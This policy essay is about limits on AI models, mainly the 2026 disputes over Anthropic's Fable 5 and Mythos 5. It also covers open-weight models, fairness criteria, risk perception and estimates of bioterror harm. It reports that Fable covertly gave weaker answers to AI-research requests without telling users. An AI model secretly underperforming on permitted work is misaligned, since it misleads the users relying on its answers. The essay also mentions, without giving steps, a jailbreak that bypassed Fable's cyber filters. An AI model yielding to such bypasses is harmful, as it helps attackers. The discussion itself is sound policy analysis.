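Open-weight models are often much cheaper than closed ones, for attackers as well as other users. AISI compared the cost of cyber tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In an older pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI used the developers' advertised prices. Because it counted only tasks that both models could do, it left out those for which a customer might most want to pay for the better model.

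Companies also report large savings. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, the online bank Revolut says it cut its coding costs by 90 per cent after moving 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. This figure is Revolut's own, covers only coding, and doesn't show whether the code was as good. Cybernews also cites a survey by the consulting firm Capgemini, in which nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more of these models over the next year, though they may not carry out those plans. Neither figure measures what open weights are worth to the whole economy, which would include savings for people who never download a model.

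Competition from open models benefits people who use closed ones. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. If customers can switch to a cheap alternative, the makers of closed models have to hold down their prices or offer more for the same money.

Open weights also make users less dependent on one supplier. When Anthropic switched off two models in June, its customers had no say, but a company running a downloaded model could have kept working. In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged that these models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. Some signatories have a commercial interest.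 Nvidia, for example, sells chips that run both open and closed models, and it gains if more organisations buy their own chips.

### Refusing some requests or withholding the weights

Limits on requests and limits on weights burden different people. A hospital that wants to summarise patients' records without letting the data leave the building loses a great deal if no good open-weight model exists. A filter on a closed model doesn't affect it, because it never asks about viruses or break-ins. A security consultant who rents a closed model doesn't need the weights, but a filter that blocks analysis of malicious software may stop her from doing her job.

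Refusing dangerous requests therefore does not take away all the benefits of open weights. A closed model that declines to write an exploit is no less private or more expensive than it was before. Withholding weights, however, affects more than would-be attackers and a few specialists, because it takes away privacy, low prices and independence from many people who would never ask for anything dangerous.

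Developers can also choose something in between. Moonshot published a model with weaker cyber skills, which preserves nearly all the benefits for the hospital. Under Brooks's rule that governments should try less burdensome measures first, a weaker model would come before a ban on publication. A developer could also publish the full weights several months late. The hospital would have to use an older model in the meantime, and software companies would get time to fix the flaws the new one can find. Z.ai's warnings to affected organisations before it released GLM-5.3 burdened its users even less, but such warnings help only with flaws that Z.ai has found and that someone can repair in time.

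Whether these compromises are enough for the most dangerous capabilities depends partly on how much open-weight models help defenders. Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web reports that Papadatos, head of SaferAI, calls that overstated. He says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" and that attackers move faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face shows what skilled defenders can do with an open-weight model, but most hospitals have no such defenders and would depend on someone else to turn the model into usable protection.

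The benefits and harms of withholding a model's weights also depend on what other developers release. When Alibaba kept its newest weights private, a hospital could use Kimi K3.1 Pro instead and an attacker could use GLM-5.3, so neither lost much. If all the leading developers withheld their weights, attackers would fall further behind, but the hospital would have to choose between using an ageing model and sending its patients' records to someone else's servers.

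## Whether the limits are fair to those they affect

Within days of releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had apologised for a restriction it had placed on the model and had to obey another from the US government. How fair each restriction was depends partly on whether fairness means treating similar cases alike, keeping burdens proportionate or following a proper procedure.

### Limits that users could not see

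Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. When a filter flagged a request about cyber security or biology, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user could see the switch. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Fable's system card, which explains that Fable would still answer requests for help with building advanced language models, but less effectively and without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

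The total burden was small, but it could be heavy for an individual. A researcher who gets a refusal can try another model within a minute. If she gets a deliberately weakened answer, she may waste weeks on it or give up a good idea because a test based on it failed. She can't appeal if she doesn't know her answer was limited.

Anthropic apologised on 11 June, after an outcry from researchers. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that hidden safeguards can be narrower and quicker to build, because users can probe visible ones for weaknesses. That is a real advantage, but Anthropic decided it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would now visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8. The company had at least disclosed the practice, which counts in its favour, but it did so in a 319-page system card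 that few customers read.

### The order of 12 June

According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the US Treasury secretary on the day of the apology with a different concern. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that made Fable identify software flaws.

The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source as saying that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In other accounts, the 90 minutes began when the written order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. The order, from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", including its own foreign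 employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a licence, but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, so users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports the government's side, as given by David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers. Sacks claimed that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. He argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says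 Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, several sources say the company knew that its release would be the first test of an executive order on AI that Trump had signed on 2 June. The White House had earlier complained that Anthropic gave a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access without any threat of export controls.

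Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the bypass as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic says the flaws were minor and already known, and that it received only verbal evidence. It also says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, and a source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to fix anything.

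Fable was still online when the order arrived, so Anthropic had evidently declined to withdraw it, whatever it said about repairs. Officials who believed that anyone could turn Fable into Mythos had good reason not to wait until Monday. But they gave no public evidence for that belief, and the evidence Anthropic later published suggests otherwise. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's report contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. If so, the marginal risk of what Amazon demonstrated was close to zero. But these are Anthropic's own tests, and Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities.

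On 15 June, security leaders at firms including Nvidia and Adobe asked the government to lift the controls, the Miami Herald (2026) reported. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to help write standards for later models, and to tell the government about any malicious activity it found. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but blocks harmless coding requests more often.

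### Whether nationality tracked danger

Lutnick based the order partly on a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls this odd because the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The essay adds that he did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

Suppose that a model has 300 million users, 100 million American and 200 million foreign, and that 30 of the 40 would-be attackers among them are foreign. Barring foreigners would shut out three-quarters of the attackers, but also two-thirds of the honest users. The chance that a particular user is an attacker would be 0.15 in a million for a foreigner and 0.10 in a million for an American, so nationality would be almost no help in identifying attackers. An attacker with a borrowed American identity would also get through.

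Nationality is a better guide to risk when the danger comes from a particular state. Vapor Panda has links to China, and a rule against Chinese military and intelligence users would at least target such groups. But Anthropic says it already blocked access from inside China. A worldwide order extended the restrictions to British hospitals, Japanese banks and the foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped repair the fault.

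The order also bound only one developer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) says it is unclear why the government singled out Anthropic, and mentions speculation that the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon played a role. Sacks denied any connection. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that within weeks OpenAI also had to submit a model to government reviews, which OpenAI called unsustainable. That made the treatment more even, but developers still had no common rule they could read in advance.

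### Whether the burden was in proportion

Anthropic had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Most of them lost little, because they could still use Opus 4.8 and rival models to write letters and code. The vetted users of Mythos 5 lost more. The jailbreak Amazon found was a poor reason to take that model from them, because it bypassed Fable's filters and these users already had a version with fewer filters. Suspected Chinese access to Mythos would have been a better reason, but Anthropic says the White House did not raise it when the two discussed the jailbreak.

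In the earlier example, defenders with a leading model fixed 20 per cent of the remaining flaws each month. At that rate, defenders who lost the model for 18 days would miss the chance to fix about an eighth of the flaws they started with. The real loss was probably smaller, since defenders could use other models in the meantime.

Suspending Fable briefly while both sides examined Amazon's report would have been defensible, because on 12 June nobody could be sure how far the bypass reached. The full 18 days are harder to justify. Officials could have tried the same requests on other models early on and, if they got the same results as Anthropic, let Fable return while the company improved its filter. They eventually let Mythos 5's American partners use it, and could have done so from the start.

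### Notice, reasons and appeal

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a company that it needs a licence. Lawfare says these letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a rule. According to Just Security, the department has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chip technology to particular customers in China, but has never issued one this broad.

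The lack of reasons is the hardest part to defend. Anthropic needed the details of the jailbreak to fix the problem, and because the letter was private, the government could have included them without revealing them to criminals. The company could apply for a licence, but only to the department that had issued the order. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic had a plausible argument that export rules exempt widely available software. The company complied and negotiated instead, which is understandable when it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

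Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the order in Congress in July. He said that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and that the law required no review by other departments (S&P Global, 2026). He may well be right about the law. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing transparent rules for everyone. The partial reversal of 26 June still left access at Lutnick's discretion, because he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

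Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The order did not meet that standard, and neither did the limits Anthropic had hidden from its users three days earlier.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Peter Swire, a former adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, compares the order with American controls on encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Stokel-Walker reports that US rules in the early 1990s treated encryption products as munitions and tightly restricted their export. Companies could sell strong encryption at home but generally had to weaken what they sent abroad. Browsers for foreign users typically had 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations, few enough for a determined attacker to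 try them all. Americans could have 128-bit keys, which allow far too many combinations for anyone to try.

The Clinton administration loosened many of these controls later in the decade. By then foreign companies also sold strong encryption, so the rules cost American firms sales without keeping it from people who wanted it. Online shops also needed it to protect customers' card numbers. Many browsers and websites still supported the weak export-grade keys years later, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attack called FREAK could make them fall back on those keys.

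Both sets of controls gave honest foreigners weaker protection because of what other foreigners might do. China's draft ban on exporting AI hacking tools would have the same drawback. But the government had a better reason to worry about Mythos than about encryption. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, even though it also hides criminals' messages, while Mythos can help its user get into someone else's computer.

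A closed model is also easier to control. People could copy encryption software and take it abroad, but Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* says that users can't download many advanced AI models. But the shutdown in June cut off Americans too. Swire thinks the government intended this and used export control only as the legal tool. If he is right, that explains why the order fitted the danger so badly, but it makes the procedure worse, because officials stated a different rule from the one they wanted.

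### Large firms and rich countries

Vetting can favour organisations that are already powerful. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 first, while foreign partners had to wait. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. Poorer countries have even less influence over which organisations are approved.

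The same paperwork also takes up a larger share of a small firm's time. If an application takes 40 hours, it uses about 1 per cent of the yearly working time of a firm with two testers, but only 0.01 per cent for a firm with 200. Nationality rules add to the work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to find every internal tool that might call a restricted model and to check which foreign employees can reach it, tasks that a large company can give to its compliance department.

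The usual argument for favoring big software makers, that they protect millions of people, is a good reason to give them access first but not to leave everyone else out. AI developers could reduce the unfairness by accepting one another's approvals, so that a small firm has to apply only once. A national cyber security agency could also vouch for hospitals and volunteers in its own country.

### Limits that suit the developer

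Anthropic's hidden limits are a clear example of a restriction that could help its developer commercially. The company's terms already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, and the limits helped enforce that ban. Anthropic also gave a safety reason, saying that recent models can speed up AI development and that it did not want to help the people most willing to break its terms. Both motives may be sincere. But outsiders should ask for better evidence when a limit protects a developer's revenue than when it reduces that revenue. The cyber filters are less suspicious in this respect because they annoy paying customers.

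Shared standards raise a similar problem. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first measure, and such a scale might have shortened the argument in June. But these companies compete with one another and with smaller developers, and Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so an independent body should have the final say over the scale.

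Developers also keep access to capabilities that they deny to others. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, that safeguards must address risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. The attack on Hugging Face supports this argument, since OpenAI's own test caused it. Developers reply that they need unfiltered models to measure dangers and build filters. That justifies access for the staff who do this work, but not for every employee. A developer's staff should meet the same conditions as customers who apply for permission to write exploits.

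### People who never use the models

So far these complaints have come mostly from people who want to use a model, or to use more of it. A patient whose operation is delayed by ransomware may never have used one. She did not agree to the risk, and she can't avoid it by choosing not to use a model.

In the earlier example, an unfiltered model led to 800 extra deaths a year, and that risk is not spread evenly. Cyberattacks do most harm to people who depend on badly defended hospitals, schools and water companies, while the model's benefits go first to its users. If eight billion people shared the risk equally, each would face a yearly risk of death of one in ten million, which many would accept in return for something useful. A filter that blocks a million requests and prevents 400 deaths moves part of the burden back to the people who chose the product, which counts in its favour in addition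 to the lives it saves.

Road traffic also endangers people who get no say in it. Pedestrians put up with cars partly because they benefit from buses and deliveries, and partly because drivers need a licence and insurance, so an injured pedestrian can usually claim compensation. Someone harmed by an AI-assisted attack will rarely find the attacker, let alone get money from them. Making developers pay for harm they could reasonably have prevented would help to compensate these victims. Money makes up for a hospital's lost income better than for deaths in an epidemic, which is one reason to rely more on prevention for biological risks.

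Stricter limits can also hurt bystanders. Mozilla's work with Mythos Preview protects Firefox users who have never heard of Claude. Swire argues that banks and other critical services should scan their systems with the best AI available, and that the United States harms its own security if its allies' infrastructure becomes weaker. While the June order was in force, a patient in Toronto had a little less protection through no fault of her own. A developer or government that claims to protect the public should therefore estimate whom a limit protects and whom it exposes.

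Bystanders are at the greatest procedural disadvantage. A user who gets a false refusal notices it and can complain, and the developer has a commercial reason to listen. But nobody tells patients when a model has helped someone plan an attack on their hospital. Developers therefore hear much more about limits that are too strict than about limits that are too loose.

Someone has to speak for bystanders, and a government is the obvious candidate, which is the best argument for the intervention in June. Officials had no product to sell, and they were willing to annoy hundreds of millions of users because they feared for everyone else. But bystanders can't tell whether a government has protected them well if it keeps its reasons private. In September, ARI (2026) published a coalition letter about the public release of the White House's AI framework. The signatories included the National Consumers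 League and Public Citizen, which represent people as consumers and citizens whether or not they use AI. In a letter of 26 June, a senator raised reports that officials had told CAISI, the government's testing centre, to stop publishing its findings on advanced models (U.S. Senate, 2026). If those reports are true, the public has lost one of the few independent sources it could have used.

### Conditions for a fair limit

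A limit on a dangerous capability would be fair to users and bystanders if it met these conditions:

1. Whoever imposes it names the capability and the harm, and has evidence that the model adds to what attackers can already get.
2. It covers every model with that capability, including a developer's use of its own, unless there is a stated reason for an exception.
3. It sorts people by what they do and how well they protect their access. Nationality counts only where there is a specific link to a hostile state.
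4. No less burdensome measure would reduce the danger enough, and the comparison includes bystanders whom the limit would leave less protected.
5. Users learn when a limit affects them and why. Only details that would help an attacker stay secret.
6. Users can appeal to someone who did not set the limit, and get an answer quickly enough for it to be useful. For a company under attack, that means within hours.
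7. Someone without a commercial interest represents the people who bear the risk, and can challenge a limit for being too loose as well as too strict.

Emergencies justify some exceptions, since a government may have to act before it can fully explain why. An emergency order should expire after a short, fixed period unless the government gives its reasons and an independent reviewer accepts them. Under a 14-day limit, the 12 June order would have expired on 26 June, the day Lutnick let the first organisations have Mythos 5 back.

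## Whether fear overstates the danger, and how to weigh it

Some psychological research supports the view that calls for limits come from fear of the unknown. The psychologist Paul Slovic studied how people judge dangerous activities and technologies, and argued in *Perception of risk* (1987) that well-meant safety policies may fail if officials don't understand those judgements. Researchers in this tradition ask people to rate many hazards on scales, then look for what the frightening ones have in common.

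*Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a review of research on how people judge hazards, identifies three main dimensions: dread, familiarity and exposure. Dread is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, deadly, unfair, involuntary and potentially catastrophic. Familiarity is low when people cannot observe the hazard, do not understand it, or would feel its effects only later. Exposure is the number of people at risk. An epidemic that someone started with an AI model's help would combine high dread, low familiarity and high exposure, whereas phishing emails are a familiar nuisance that most people know how to delete. This research therefore suggests that people would fear the epidemic more, even if all the damage in a given year came from phishing.

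This explains a fear without showing that it is mistaken. People also dread nuclear war, and they are right to. Some parts of dread are themselves reasons for concern, such as the fact that an epidemic's victims never agreed to the risk. Unfamiliarity is a worse guide because it depends on what the person judging knows. Still, when nobody has experience of a danger, the range of possible outcomes is wider, and some may be very bad.

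The same psychology can also lead people to underestimate a danger. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which applies Slovic's approach to AI, notes that research on technologies such as nuclear energy and genetically modified food consistently finds that people tend to see the technologies they find useful as safer. Someone who uses Claude every day to tidy up spreadsheets may underestimate how much it could help an attacker. This tendency is especially misleading for dual-use abilities, since a model that gets better at virology becomes both more useful and more dangerous.

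Psychology can thus cast doubt on either side's instincts. A better check is to compare past fears with what happened.

### GPT-2

The standard example of an exaggerated fear is GPT-2, an early language model that could write coherent paragraphs. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced that the company would withhold the trained model because of concerns about malicious use. OpenAI published a much smaller version instead and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure.

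According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI announced in May that it would publish the model in stages. A medium version came first, followed by a large one in August and the full one in November. Meanwhile, several outside researchers had reproduced all or part of the work, and one had announced that he would publish his copy in defiance.

When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some grounds for concern, because researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. But readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next largest version's (6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72), which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

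As far as anyone could tell after nine months, GPT-2 was much less dangerous than OpenAI had feared. But this is weaker evidence that such fears are overstated than critics suggest. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat, and machine-written propaganda is hard to spot, so some misuse may have gone unnoticed. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which the company considered too inaccurate to use alone. OpenAI had also described the danger as a concern it wanted to investigate, and it could have been right to investigate even though the result was reassuring.

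Some early research on biology also failed to establish a danger. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes an exercise in which three groups of three or four students without scientific training used language models to plan a biological attack. No group attempted the task with only the internet, so the exercise could not measure how much the models added.

### Forecasts that were too high and too low

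Forecasts are easier to check than fears, because the forecaster has to give a number. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Before anyone knew the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices, the institute asked 77 people what share of each group in the trial would complete all three core tasks. Thirty were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virology experts.

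| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The groups were small, so the differences between them are uncertain, but nearly everyone's forecasts were too high.

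The forecasters overestimated beginners as well as AI. The virologists expected 30 per cent of novices to succeed without any model, more than four times the actual share. Perhaps people who have practised a skill for years forget how hard it was to learn. The virologists thought the models would raise the success rate by only about a third, while the superforecasters expected the rate to double, which the trial was too small to rule out. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the truth, but most of their error came from overestimating novices rather than from fear of AI.

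The institute also asked the forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent. Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent. That is a small change after such a surprising result, but it makes sense if the forecasters believed that most of the risk came from accidents, states and trained people, because a trial with novices provides little evidence about any of those.

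An earlier study by the same institute found experts making the opposite mistake. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and most expected it to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

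Experts expected AI to take a long time to acquire written skill in virology, and they expected that skill to matter a great deal. AI acquired it early, but it made little difference for novices in a laboratory that summer. The median expert in the earlier study put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the top team. AI has since met that condition, yet the later group of 77 still gave a median of only 0.3 per cent. The later group were different people answering a slightly different question, so experts may not have changed their minds, but their lower estimate is a good reason not to treat 1.5 per cent as the current risk.

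These errors suggest being more sceptical that a test score will translate into practical success in biology, and less sceptical that models will soon pass a harder test. In cyber security, test results are closer to real attacks because a model can carry out the work itself. The errors don't show that experts in general exaggerate or are complacent.

The forecasters may also be repeating the earlier mistake. After seeing the results, they expected 7 per cent of novices with models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. That would be slow progress compared with almost every AI benchmark, though the trial gave them good reason to think that laboratory work differs from benchmarks.

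### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some critics think that AI companies encourage fear because it is good marketing. In The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, the columnist Parmy Olson describes Anthropic's warnings about Mythos in April 2026 as part of a pattern that includes GPT-2. OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release but later released it, and in her account this only made people more curious about the company. Olson cites research going back to the 1940s which found that admitting the weaknesses of a case can make it more persuasive, especially to a sceptical audience. She also points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it announced the dangers of Mythos in a slick video.

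An essay in Prospect argues more broadly that the industry has set the terms of the debate by presenting its technology as the work of men so clever that only they can understand the danger. Journalists then treat worried employees as authorities and give much less attention to outside critics such as the linguist Emily Bender.

A commercial motive is a good reason to check a warning, but it does not make the warning false. Burglar alarm companies, for example, profit from fear of a real danger. Olson herself calls the evidence about Mythos "unsettling" and says that outsiders without access to the model can hardly tell how far Anthropic was scaremongering. The Prospect essay, which is mostly about predictions of human extinction, accepts that malicious people could use AI to disrupt the internet and perhaps, with difficulty, to help make biological weapons.

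Since Olson wrote, outsiders have checked much of what Anthropic claimed about hacking. Mozilla has repaired the flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox, and AISI has watched the model take over a simulated network. Nobody had comparable evidence about GPT-2. But in biology, most of the evidence about the newest models still comes from the companies that sell them. The suspicion that their claims are marketing therefore deserves more weight there, and an independent trial would address it better than another system card.

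A related criticism is that dramatic warnings distract people from harm that AI already does. Jack Stilgoe of University College London, whom the essay quotes, worries that rules built around "a future fantasy" would let the industry escape scrutiny for its present conduct. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this claim in experiments published in 2025. They found that people who read apocalyptic warnings about AI remained aware of its present harms. But the experiments covered only public awareness. Legislators have less room to take up extra topics, and a committee that can pass only one AI bill a year may not address fraud if it chooses to legislate on epidemics.

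### The encryption warnings of December 2026

Some warnings depend on evidence that outsiders are not allowed to see. A recent case involves encryption, which protects bank transfers, medical records and state secrets.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical way to attack the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. These experimental machines may one day break much of today's encryption. Sabin (2026), in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*, reports that a group of independent cryptographers concluded the new method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical.

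Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the agency called these discoveries, along with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said in a joint statement that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

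Both statements can be true, because a threat may be serious without being immediate or widespread. This is especially so for encryption, since spies can copy scrambled data now and read it later if they find a way. If a clinic's patient records must stay private for 20 years, someone who copies them today has until 2046 to break the code. Readers could still get very different impressions depending on which phrase a headline used.

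The agencies did not say which companies had made the discoveries or which kinds of encryption they affected. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that it was unclear whether the warning referred to Anthropic's research at all. The NSA's advice offers a little evidence. The agency told operators to remove several older encryption methods that lack government approval, but did not say that anyone had broken them. It suggested a larger version of RSA, a widely used older method, as a stopgap, and left the post-quantum standards that Anthropic's models had studied unchanged. It would be unlikely to give this advice if it thought that someone could already break the larger version of RSA or the post-quantum standards, although a secretive agency may not reveal everything it knows through its advice.

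Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to upgrade quickly. Upgrading is sensible even for someone who distrusts the NSA. Because of quantum computers, an order that President Trump signed in June already required federal bodies to upgrade their most important systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on the type of encryption. A company that takes the December warning seriously is mostly doing work early that it would have had to do anyway. It may replace some equipment sooner than planned, but its systems will be safer whether or not the secret discoveries prove important.

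The same secret evidence would be a much weaker basis for restricting an AI model. Users would lose something useful, gain nothing if the warning was wrong, and have no way to find out whether it was. When officials cannot publish their evidence, they should first look for a measure that is worth taking even if they are mistaken. If they still want to restrict a model, independent specialists with security clearance should examine the evidence, much as the outside cryptographers examined Anthropic's.

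In this case the government did choose to strengthen defences. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies said in a joint statement that they expect criminals and hostile states to obtain these AI capabilities eventually. The administration wants to modernise digital systems before that happens.

### Calculating the expected harm

Since fears and forecasts can be wrong in either direction, it helps to break a judgement about a limit into parts that people can argue about separately. The simplest calculation is:

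**expected harm prevented per year = rise in yearly probability × size of the harm × share of the rise that the limit prevents**

Parry and colleagues' survey gives figures for the first part. The institute asked its forecasters to imagine that a future trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with models and 5 per cent without. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak then rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, an increase of 0.4 percentage points, or 0.004. If the outbreak would kill 100,000 people and a limit on AI models would prevent half the increase, the limit would save an average of 0.004 × 100,000 × 0.5 = 200 lives a year. If the outbreak would kill ten million, the limit would save 20,000 a year.

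The table shows how the result changes with the number of deaths and the effectiveness of the limit, with the rise held at 0.4 points. The middle row uses the central estimate of deaths from *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025).

| Deaths in one outbreak | Limit prevents 10% of the rise | Limit prevents 50% | Limit prevents 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40 a year | 200 a year | 360 a year |
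| 2.5 million | 1,000 a year | 5,000 a year | 9,000 a year |
| 10 million | 4,000 a year | 20,000 a year | 36,000 a year |

These are averages over many years. In most years the limit would save nobody, and in a very rare year it would prevent a catastrophe.

The inputs are uncertain for several reasons. No trial has found a fivefold gain, and the forecasters predicted a 7 per cent success rate with models in 2026, which is barely above what novices achieved without them. If that prediction is right, models add almost no risk from novices, and a limit aimed at novices would have almost no benefit. The estimates behind the median also vary widely. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates for the basic risk ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range.

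The survey's definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents, which a chatbot filter might do little to prevent. It also included outbreaks that killed fewer than 100,000 people but did a trillion dollars of damage. Forecasters who expected a fivefold rise may have assumed that every leading model, including the downloadable ones, would give such help. If so, limiting one company's model would remove only part of the rise.

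The figure of one half for the limit's effectiveness is an assumption. The institute's earlier study gives some idea of what stronger measures might do. The experts thought that the yearly risk would rise from 0.3 to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and that safeguards would bring it back to 0.4 per cent, removing about nine-tenths of the rise. Together, these safeguards required leading models to have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and suppliers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. The study does not show how much of the benefit would come from the limits on models.

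Righetti instead estimates how many people could make a dangerous virus, what share of them would try in a given year, how many the authorities would stop, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people it would kill. He considers only individuals and very small groups. His AI scenario assumes more than a better chatbot. It requires models that enable an extra 10 per cent of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that also help them plan an attack.

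In that scenario, Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. A limit that prevented half of the added deaths would save 6,000 lives a year. The six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his work expected deaths to rise from 2,000 to 8,000, so by their figures the same limit would save 3,000.

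Both figures fall well within the range in the table, but this agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the estimates are not fully independent. The Forecasting Research Institute helped with Righetti's survey, and everyone studying the question has to rely on the same few past attacks. Righetti's 90 per cent range for deaths in the AI scenario is also wide, running from 1,200 to 305,000 a year.

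### Which number decides the answer

Among these inputs, the size of the harm varies most. Raising the death toll from 100,000 to ten million multiplies the result by 100, whereas using the 1.2-point rise from the institute's earlier study instead of the 0.4-point rise only triples it.

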